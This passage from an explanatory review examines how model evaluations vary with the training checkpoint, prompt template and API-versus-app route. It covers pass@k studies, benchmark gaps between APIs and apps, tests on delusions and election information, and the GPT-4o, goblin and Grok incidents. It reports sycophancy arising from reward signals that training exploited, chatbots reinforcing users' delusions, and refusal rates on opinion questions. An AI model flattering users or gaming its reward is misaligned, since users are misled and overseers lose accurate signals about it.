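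A model given hundreds of attempts may reach some correct answers by luck, so the team checked by hand the written reasoning for the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one sound chain of reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them soundly. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, since a program has to pass all its tests, and the curves for programming looked the same.

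The paper has weaker evidence for its broader claim that all the reasoning in the trained models already exists in the base models. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The trained model's responses were also highly probable under the base model, but that analysis covers only two problems, with 16 responses from each model.

The claim that an ability "already exists" in the base model also needs a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce a correct solution to almost any problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would succeed with enough attempts. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the trained model solves it half the time, most people would say that training had added an ability.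 The result from Yue and colleagues is better read as a claim about what base models can do in a feasible number of attempts, up to about a thousand.

They also found that distillation behaved differently. A Qwen model trained on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every $k$ they tested. So the dispute is mainly about reinforcement learning, since few people doubt that examples from a stronger model can teach a weaker one something new.

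*ProRL* (2025), by Nvidia researchers, reports the opposite result for reinforcement learning. They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the frozen reference model with a recent checkpoint, so that the model could keep moving away from its starting point. The trained model beat the starting model across a wide range of $k$, including on some tasks where the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak.

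These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model past its base, and *ProRL* comes close to testing this. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a small weight to their training, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell a lot, but they didn't report resetting the reference model. The studies differ in length of training, range of tasks and handling of the reference model, so it's hard to tell which difference matters most.

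The experiments also started from different kinds of model. *ProRL* started from a model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues used true base checkpoints for mathematics, but for programming and images they used models that were already instruction-tuned or distilled, because reinforcement learning works poorly without that step. Both papers use the term "base model", but in many of these experiments it means only the model before this round of reinforcement learning.

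Olmo 3 RL-Zero avoids that problem by starting directly from the base checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved its pass@32 on two years of AIME problems, and concluded that the training had pushed the model beyond its initial capabilities. They had removed test questions from the training data, and they ran a control with random rewards to check that the gains didn't come from memorised answers. But in several of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, the base model took the lead only after more than 32 attempts, so this result doesn't settle whether the training added new capabilities.

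Another RL-Zero experiment supports the idea that the results of tuning depend on what the base model has already learned. It applied the same reinforcement learning to two early versions of the base model with different mid-training data. The version with too little reasoning data never learned to write longer solutions or to use techniques such as backtracking and checking its answers.

Work from 2026 supports both sides of the debate over whether tuning adds abilities or draws out those the base model already has. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if the training follows a curriculum, a planned progression of problems. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) studies one narrow habit, the "wait" that reasoning models write before reconsidering a step. It traces the word through series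 of checkpoints and concludes that the models inherit it. *Represented but misread* argues that post-training changes how a model reads out information it already represents, which also fits the view that tuning draws out existing abilities.

The most reasonable conclusion for now is that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly make existing solutions more likely, while distillation can add new ones and long runs of reinforcement learning may too. The models Ai2 released with *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026 should make this easier to test. The release includes five small base models with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can apply the same tuning at many points in pretraining and see when it begins to work. Ai2 reports that even the smallest models, starting at 275 million parameters, improved substantially in mathematics after a modest amount of tuning.

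The relevant score depends on how the model is used. For someone who asks a chatbot one question, it is pass@1, and the tuned model is better. A company that can check answers automatically might generate hundreds of attempts and keep a correct one, so the base model could be the better choice for hard problems. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could ever produce something dangerous learns little from a single attempt.

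### Base models that already answer questions

All these comparisons assume that the base model is untuned, which is hard to believe of some base models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template or instructions. Another model judged whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and the team called it a nearly pure base model. Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often when a template presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

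Qwen's developers had disclosed that they used question-and-answer data from a chat model when pretraining the mathematics versions of Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the training text joined each question directly to its answer, which would explain why prompting with only the question works so well. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly attributes the ability of Qwen2.5 base models to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining. It warns that these models may not represent base models in general, so its experiments also included Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models.

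This affects the dispute over reinforcement learning, because much of the evidence, including most of Yue and colleagues' work on mathematics, comes from Qwen2.5 models. If pretraining had already taught those models to answer questions and write out solutions, there was less for reinforcement learning to add. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen's data can't be the whole explanation.

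The same caution applies to habits that people attribute to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became famous for an "aha moment" during training, when it began to stop and reconsider its own work. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back to check problems. R1-Zero did this more often, but its responses with such phrases weren't necessarily more accurate.

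Olmo 3's mid-training data included instructions and thinking traces. To measure their effect, Ettinger and colleagues trained on an intermediate version of the data mix with and without them, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including them raised the average on the base-model tests from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Every other group of tests improved as well. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to include such data, even if leaving it out would give a purer base model, so a model labelled "base" may have been trained on instructions.

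### How prompt format biases the comparison

Some experiments give base models plain text and tuned models a chat template, so a difference in the results could come from either the format or the training. The University of New Mexico's comparison of two Mistral models has this problem. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of what models write about themselves, used the same design with OLMo checkpoints, but two of its analyses avoid the problem. One measures probabilities in the same way at every stage, and the other compares only base checkpoints, 32 in total, which all received the same format.

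Using one format for everything creates a different bias. Liu and colleagues in Singapore tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks with four kinds of prompt. These are its average scores:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Template from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 23.8 |
| Qwen's own mathematics template | 26.5 |
| The bare question | 38.2 |

Suppose a team trains this model with the DeepSeek-R1 template, tests it with the same template before and after, and sees the average rise from 0 to 38. Only the weights changed between the two tests, but the untrained model could have scored 38 without the template. The training may have only recovered the points that the model lost by using the template.

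Yue and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same prompt, usually the one used in reinforcement learning, with no worked examples. This probably favours the trained model at $k=1$, because only that model had been trained with the prompt. The base model's lead at large $k$ is more convincing because it came despite this disadvantage.

Formatting can also ruin a score without affecting the underlying skill. The chat markers that Ettinger and colleagues removed from Olmo 3's mid-training data had this effect. In a trial, the model scored 49.4 on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, when the data had no chat formatting and 0 when it had the markers, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answers in the output. Replacing the markers with ordinary text brought the score back to 46.0.

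The best design tests each checkpoint in both formats and reports all four results. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports three of them, which was enough to separate the effect of tuning from that of the template. If there is only room for one number per checkpoint, the most useful is its score with the prompt that worked best for it, reported alongside that prompt. The researcher should choose the prompt using separate questions, because choosing it on the test itself inflates the score.

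### Claims that should name a stage

Some facts about a model, such as its number of weights and layers, normally stay true from the base checkpoint to the last tuned one, but statements about its behaviour rarely do. The table lists some common claims and the details each one needs.

| Claim | Details to add |
|---|---|
| "The model is overconfident" | The checkpoint, the test, and whether the tester used the chat template |
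| "The model is good at mathematics" | The checkpoint. On AIME 2025, the tuned versions of Olmo 3 7B in the table above range from 7.2 to 64.6 |
| "Reinforcement learning raised the score by 30 points" | The checkpoint it started from, the prompt for each test, and the number of attempts |
| "Reinforcement learning taught the model to check its work" | How often the starting checkpoint already did so |
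| "The base model can't do this" | The prompts and number of attempts, and whether its training included instruction data |

For a model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, outsiders can test only the tuned version that the developer serves. They can show that it's overconfident or good at mathematics, but not which stage of training made it so.

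## Tests of the same model through the API and the app

In 2023 the *Washington Post* and *Forbes* covered a study that concluded ChatGPT leaned to the political left, but the researchers had tested text-davinci-003 through OpenAI's API, not ChatGPT. They used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". For each statement, they asked the model for its own view, then for the views of an average Democrat and an average Republican, and they repeated this 100 times. The model's own answers closely matched those it gave for a Democrat and had no significant relation to those it gave for a Republican.

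The researchers defended this choice in an appendix. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT came from the GPT-3.5 series, and text-davinci-003 belonged to that series. Both points are true, but models in the same series can be tuned very differently, and tuning largely determines whether a model gives a political opinion or declines to. The researchers also asked ChatGPT directly. It answered that it did not use text-davinci-003, and it gave its own size as 774 million parameters in one reply and 175 billion in the next. The denial was correct, but it was weak evidence because ChatGPT's answers about itself were unreliable.

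In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT itself. When set to GPT-4, it refused to give an opinion on 52 of them (84%) and answered only five directly. With GPT-3.5, which most people used because it was free, it refused on 33 (53%) and answered 24 directly. In the original study, text-davinci-003 never refused.

The prompts differed as well as the models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor had simply asked for ChatGPT's opinion. When they made it pick from a list of options, both settings gave a direct answer about 80% of the time, up from 8% for GPT-4. The original study's prompt was stricter still, since it ruled out any explanation and required answers in a fixed format. The rest of the difference could come from that wording or from the model.

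The prompt had other faults that would have harmed a study of any model. It put dozens of statements into one request, so earlier answers could influence later ones, and it relied on the model to supply the typical Democrat's and Republican's views. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that when Colin Fraser reversed the order, so that the prompt asked about the Republican first, the model's "own" answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time. This casts doubt on the result even as a description of text-davinci-003. The objection about the wrong model is narrower, since even a perfect questionnaire would have revealed only the leanings of text-davinci-003, not those of ChatGPT.

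Researchers have to send the same prompts through the API and the app at the same time to find out how much the choice between them matters.

### Seven chatbots and nine benchmarks

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps with their APIs between March and May 2026. They matched seven options from the apps' menus to the closest names on the companies' APIs. For GPT 5.4 Thinking they used the dated snapshot gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, and for GPT 5.3 Instant the moving alias gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Gemini 3 Flash Fast and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking share one API name and differ only in how much thinking the developer requests.

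Six of the nine benchmarks test general ability. For these, the team used 858 questions instead of the original 28,659, because collecting answers through a website is slow. The other three are BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes; AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge; and AITA, which tests for sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user. AITA takes posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post also has a version with the moral roles reversed, and the model loses credit if it sides with the writer both times.

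The team tried to remove every other difference between the two routes. Their software opened a new chat for each question, with memory and personalisation off. Once all the app and API sessions were ready, it submitted the question to all of them within seconds. It then stripped the formatting from the app's replies and graded both sets in the same way. The team ran each question five times on each route. They switched off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude, but Gemini had no such switch, so they added an instruction not to search.

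On average, systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6 points. All seven systems did worse in the app, with gaps ranging from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. For comparison, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API.

The gap between the API and the app varied a lot between tests. On ARC, a set of school science questions, both scored about 99%. GPT 5.3 Instant scored two to three points higher in the app on BBQ and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending. The largest gap was on AITA, where Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer of both versions 27% of the time through the API and 56% of the time in the app, giving it scores of 72.6% and 44.2%.

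AITA also raises the mean of the nine benchmark gaps, which is about 3.5 points with it and 2.4 without it. Users of these apps can therefore expect answers that are slightly less accurate and considerably more agreeable than the API scores suggest.

The apps were also less consistent than the API. Two runs of the same question gave the same result, right or wrong, 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the apps.

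### Rankings

Many readers of benchmarks care less about a score than about which model comes first. Wang and colleagues compared the order of the seven systems on the two routes using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, its formula is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of systems, and $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s two ranks. The result is 1 if the order is the same on both routes, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The results for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, show how it works:

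| System | API score | API rank | App score | App rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4% | 1 | 96.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 95.7% | 2 | 91.8% | 6 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.1% | 3 | 93.0% | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 95.0% | 4 | 93.4% | 3 | 1 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 94.4% | 5 | 91.6% | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 93.4% | 6 | 93.8% | 2 | 16 |
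| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 7 | 93.0% | 4 | 9 |

(Haiku and Sonnet have the same app score after rounding. The order shown here matches the published correlation.)

The last column adds up to 50, so $\rho = 1 - 300/336 = 0.11$. Opus ranked first both through the API and in the app, but otherwise a chatbot's API rank on MMLU was almost no help in predicting its rank in the app.

The correlation averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks, but small changes can reorder a ranking when scores are close. On MMLU, all seven API scores lie within 3.4 points of each other, so even a second batch of API runs might not reproduce the order exactly. On AA-Omniscience, where scores run from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. Large differences on an API leaderboard probably hold in the app, but small ones often don't.

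Small differences can still affect a choice between two models from the same company. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored five points higher than Haiku 4.5 through the API but slightly lower in the app.

### Looking for the cause of the gap

The system prompt is an obvious possible cause, because the app adds one and a plain API request doesn't. For five of the seven systems, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the system prompt to their API requests. This made the API almost as inconsistent as the app, with agreement between runs falling from 97.2% to 95.4%, compared with 94.8% in the app. But the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real prompts could have a larger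 effect.

The team also varied the randomness of the output and the amount of reasoning on four models. Changing the randomness made no significant difference to accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons, where it moved GPT 5.4's score on HellaSwag by up to 2.2 points.

This evidence is limited because these comparisons covered only HellaSwag and BBQ, and the gaps were much larger on AITA and WinoGrande. On WinoGrande, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app, and two app runs gave the same result only 77.5% of the time. The experiment can't rule out that the app allowed less thinking time or that a router sometimes sent the question to a weaker model, and either would be consistent with those figures.

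The main limitation of these tests is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that the app and the API use the same checkpoint. OpenAI could, for example, serve ChatGPT users a checkpoint with an extra round of tuning for conversation, or a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run. In either case, some of the gap between the app and the API would come from different weights rather than from the wrapper.

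Even when the questions are sent at the same moment, the app and the API could be running different versions of the model. The API name for GPT 5.4 Thinking referred to a snapshot from 5 March, while data collection continued until 24 May. If OpenAI had updated the app in between, the team would have compared a new model in the app with an old one on the API.

A company choosing a chatbot for its staff only needs to know that the API score doesn't reliably predict the app score, which is true whatever the cause. Wang and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT's system prompt or filters make the model less accurate. To support that claim, a researcher would first have to rule out the possibility that the app and the API ran different checkpoints.

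The tests also covered only one subscription plan per company. The ChatGPT plan was Enterprise, so someone on the free plan might see a different gap between the API and the app. Most of the test questions have a single right answer, so they don't resemble how people usually talk to a chatbot.

### Long conversations about delusions

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the API and the app in longer and more personal conversations. In autumn 2025 they ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using 14 opening messages. Some of these messages suggested mania or psychosis, such as one from a user who had slept two hours and felt that the lifts in the building were responding to their thoughts. Others raised conspiracy theories about vaccines or weather control.

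Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking. For the app conversations, research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the replies back. For the API conversations, software sent its messages to chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, OpenAI's aliases for the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT".

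Two research assistants graded every reply. They marked each instance of harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and each instance of helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model and route | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
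|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. But GPT-5 did slightly better through the API.

The evidence for the GPT-4o difference is fairly strong, but the GPT-5 difference is much less certain. GPT-5's two scores for harmful behaviour are only 0.31 apart, less than either standard error. Its gap in helpful behaviour is larger, but with 14 conversations on each route, that could also be chance. The safest reading is that GPT-4o's large gap didn't reappear in GPT-5, and that the direction of GPT-5's gap is still unclear.

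The graders often disagreed about individual replies, with a correlation of 0.52 between their scores for harmful and helpful behaviour. But the overall pattern was the same whichever grader the team used, including GPT-5.

GPT-4o's results may have differed between the app and the API because ChatGPT didn't always use GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced that the app might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of such switching on the API. They couldn't check whether the app switched models during their tests, but if it did, some of the better replies labelled "GPT-4o" came from another model.

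GPT-4o's API conversations at first showed more delusion reinforcement and escalation than those in the app, but the difference had disappeared after about turn 15. A five-turn test would therefore have found a larger gap than a test that looked only at the last five turns.

GPT-5's behaviour through the API also changed over time. An earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, had tested GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's release. Kirgis and colleagues compared the SpiralBench results for the same 14 opening messages with their own from early October, using GPT-5 to grade both. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one in August, but by October helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. GPT-4o's API results stayed about the same, so a change in the test itself is unlikely to explain the reversal.

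Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if a model can change this much under the same name. That is fair for the app, which most people use, but goes too far for the API as a whole. They used a moving alias, and developers who need stable behaviour can usually choose a dated snapshot instead. App users can't, and a safety score for ChatGPT from August 2025 would have been badly misleading by October.

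### Moderation and personality tests

Content moderation is another likely source of differences, because operators can attach filters to one route and not the other. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) examines such disparities between APIs and web apps. Comparisons of this kind have to define a refusal carefully because a block can look different on each route, as with Fable's classifiers. A researcher who counts only replies containing "I can't help with that" would miss some blocks on both routes.

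In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 models through APIs and compared seven of them with their app versions. The API answers showed less hostility and aggression than the app answers. On this measure, the result is the reverse of what many people would expect, since the company adds its own instructions and filters to the app.

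But this comparison changed several things at once. The app answers came from 15 volunteers using their own accounts, which could hold memories of earlier chats. The API prompt asked for the first answer that came to mind, while the app prompt asked for an accurate answer that matched the model's "state". The paper also calls what seems to be one model both "GPT-5.6-Luna" and "GPT-6-Luna", which makes it harder to know exactly what the team compared.

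Fedorinina and colleagues also looked for signs that the apps had adapted to their users. The volunteers filled in the same questionnaires, and each person's scores correlated with their chatbot's, at between 0.44 and 0.88 across 40 scales. This alone is not good evidence of adaptation. If most people and most chatbots score low on depression and high on, say, conscientiousness, a volunteer's scores will also correlate with those of a stranger's chatbot. The study did not test whether volunteers resembled their own chatbot more than other people's chatbots.

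These studies disagree about whether models behave worse through the API or the app. Wang and colleagues found less sycophancy through the API for six of seven systems, and Fedorinina and colleagues found less hostility through the API. Kirgis and colleagues found far more harmful behaviour through the API for GPT-4o, but little difference for GPT-5. So there's no standard correction for turning an API result into an app result. A researcher who wants to describe the app has to test it directly, or at least repeat a sample of the questions in it.

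### The October 2026 voting test

A dispute before the US midterm elections shows what can happen when it is unclear whether a test used the API or the app. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) presented results from Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit she founded. The nonprofit had commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions, worded as in Google's autocomplete suggestions, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. By late October, the researchers had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

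In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained something wrong or outdated. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. McQue (2026) reported both positions for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Gardner's announcement names the products but not the model versions or access routes, so its readers couldn't have anticipated the objection.

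Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because someone who calls Claude through the API gets neither the TurboVote banner nor the Claude.ai system prompt. But the banner doesn't correct the answer it appears next to. If Claude gives the wrong deadline, the banner only gives the user an easy way to check it.

Web search matters more for accuracy because the training data may not include this year's deadlines. The researchers collected about 1.57 million citations, an average of roughly ten per answer across all seven products, which suggests that search was usually on. But that average doesn't show how often Claude searched, so this part of the objection is unresolved.

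The nonprofit's reply is the right kind of answer because it compares the two routes directly. How convincing it is depends on how many questions the researchers repeated, whether they did so on the same days, and what they meant by "comparable". If they asked 100 questions on each route and Claude's true error rate was one in three on both, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points. A small check could therefore miss a real difference or suggest one that doesn't exist.

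If the reply is correct, the figure of one in three fairly describes what Claude's users saw. Otherwise, it describes Claude with part of its wrapper missing, which is still relevant to any company that builds a voting assistant on the API.

An earlier test handled this better. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes how election officials and other experts rated 130 answers from five models in January 2024 and judged half of them inaccurate. It gives the exact model versions, such as GPT-4-0613 and Llama-2-70b-chat-hf. It also says the team used APIs, and warns that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots.

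According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Anthropic announced in mid-February 2024 that it would try out a pop-up in its chatbot that sent people with election questions to TurboVote. If the team had repeated the test through the API a month later, the results would not have shown the change.

Tests of the app need the same care, because an account can affect the answers. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a test from January and February 2026 that used ChatGPT on a free account, Google's AI in a private browser session, and Google's AI on an account with a history of browsing election-sceptic pages. Readers can see which results came from which conditions, and another team could run a similar test.

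### What medical studies report

Medicine has the best figures on how often researchers identify the chatbot they tested, because doctors have published hundreds of studies on whether chatbots give good health advice. Two reviews from 2025 seem at first to conflict. One, in *JAMA Network Open*, found that 136 of 137 such studies had tested closed models without giving enough information to identify the version. The other, in the *Korean Journal of Radiology*, found that 154 of 159 studies of language models in leading medical journals had reported the version.

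The two teams probably meant different things by "version". "We used GPT-4" names a version in the everyday sense, but it doesn't identify the snapshot or whether the study used ChatGPT or the API. Nearly all studies name the model, but almost none give those further details.

The second review also found that only about half of the 159 studies gave the date of their questions, and only ten stated whether the model could search the web. Only 24 clearly described how they had dealt with the randomness of the answers.

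Two reporting guidelines are meant to fix this. MI-CLEAR-LLM, published in 2024, is a short checklist for studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare. CHART, published in 2025, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and has 12 main items divided into 39 parts. The table shows their recommendations on the points most relevant here.

| Question | MI-CLEAR-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|
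| Which model? | Name, version, manufacturer and end date of the training data | Name, version and date of release or last update; whether the model is open or closed |
| How did the researchers reach it? | Whether it had access to the web; a 2025 update also covers APIs and models that researchers run themselves | Route of access |
| When? | Date of the questions | Date and place of the questions |
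| What did they send? | Exact wording of the prompts, and whether the questions shared a chat | The prompts and how the researchers developed them; whether each prompt had a separate chat |
| How did they deal with randomness? | Number of attempts, how they combined the results, and settings such as temperature | Full set of responses, so that readers can see the variation |

Following either guideline would have exposed the main weakness in the political-bias study. The study would have had to name "text-davinci-003" where readers expected the product's name, making the mismatch with a conclusion about ChatGPT obvious. If the voting report had followed CHART's item on the route of access, readers would have known which answers came from Claude.ai and which from the API.

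CHART also asks whether the researchers tested a base model or a tuned one. The GPT-4 in ChatGPT is a tuned model, but researchers could easily report it as a base model if they use that term for any model they haven't tuned further themselves.

Researchers who test ChatGPT can't report its checkpoint or full system prompt, even if a guideline requires it, because they don't know them. Testing a dated API snapshot gives a more complete record, but fewer patients use the API. A medical team with enough time could run the full set of questions on the snapshot and a random sample of them in the app on the same day. The difference between the two results on that sample would give readers a rough idea of how far the full result applies to the app.

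## Incidents traced to a single layer

Outside researchers can measure a gap between an app and its API, but they can rarely find the cause. The company that runs the product has the earlier checkpoints, the exact prompts and the server logs. After several public failures in 2025 and 2026, developers used these to find the cause and published their findings. The reports show how engineers locate a fault, though each company had an interest in what it blamed.

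### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI traced the change to tuning. Its reinforcement learning scores each response with several reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited flattery.

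An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.86 and the flattering one 0.66. At 50%, the frank answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects OpenAI fitted a separate reward model to the thumbs data and that the training exploited it too easily.

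None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but it had done well in a trial with a small number of users. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so flattery that users liked could count as an improvement in both training and testing.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the worst effects of the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit had not changed the weights, so the tendency to flatter remained until OpenAI loaded the earlier checkpoint.

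The first step, an edit to the system prompt, misled people about the cause. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) then compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the edit. The old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". But OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. An instruction can counteract behavior that comes from training, so a successful prompt edit doesn't show that the prompt was at fault.

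Outsiders could use the leaked prompts to confirm the edit, but not the diagnosis. Lambert complained that the faulty version had no official identifier, and after OpenAI withdrew it, nobody outside the company could compare it with the old version by running both. OpenAI's account is the only source for the role of the reward signals, and OpenAI called that part an early assessment.

### Goblins in GPT-5.5

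OpenAI took months to find a stranger tuning fault. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the first evidence suggested a problem in the wrapper. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. Responses using that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

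The prompt explained only part of this. Engineers compared answers to the same reinforcement learning problems and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI had applied the reward only under that prompt, but the training changed weights that every conversation uses. Some of the model's answers containing these words probably also became examples for later instruction tuning.

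OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which had never offered the personality but had started training before OpenAI found the cause. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data. As a stopgap, it also added an instruction not to mention goblins for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool.

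Outsiders could check more here than in the GPT-4o case, because Codex keeps its instructions on the user's computer. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a comment that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, made the day before OpenAI's explanation. He had noticed the odd instruction and inferred that the model would otherwise "mention goblins a lot". OpenAI then published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone could compare how the same weights behaved with and without it, although the reward data stayed private.

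### Grok's altered instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. It added that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

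xAI reversed the change and, as IT-Online reported, promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The symptom fits its account well. The replies turned to one topic whatever the question, and they stopped within hours, which would be very fast for retraining. But xAI didn't say who had made the change, and it had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

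On 8 July the @grok bot posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI disabled it that afternoon and later wrote on X that the cause was "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which was "independent of the underlying language model". For 16 hours, the updated code had added old instructions to the bot's input.

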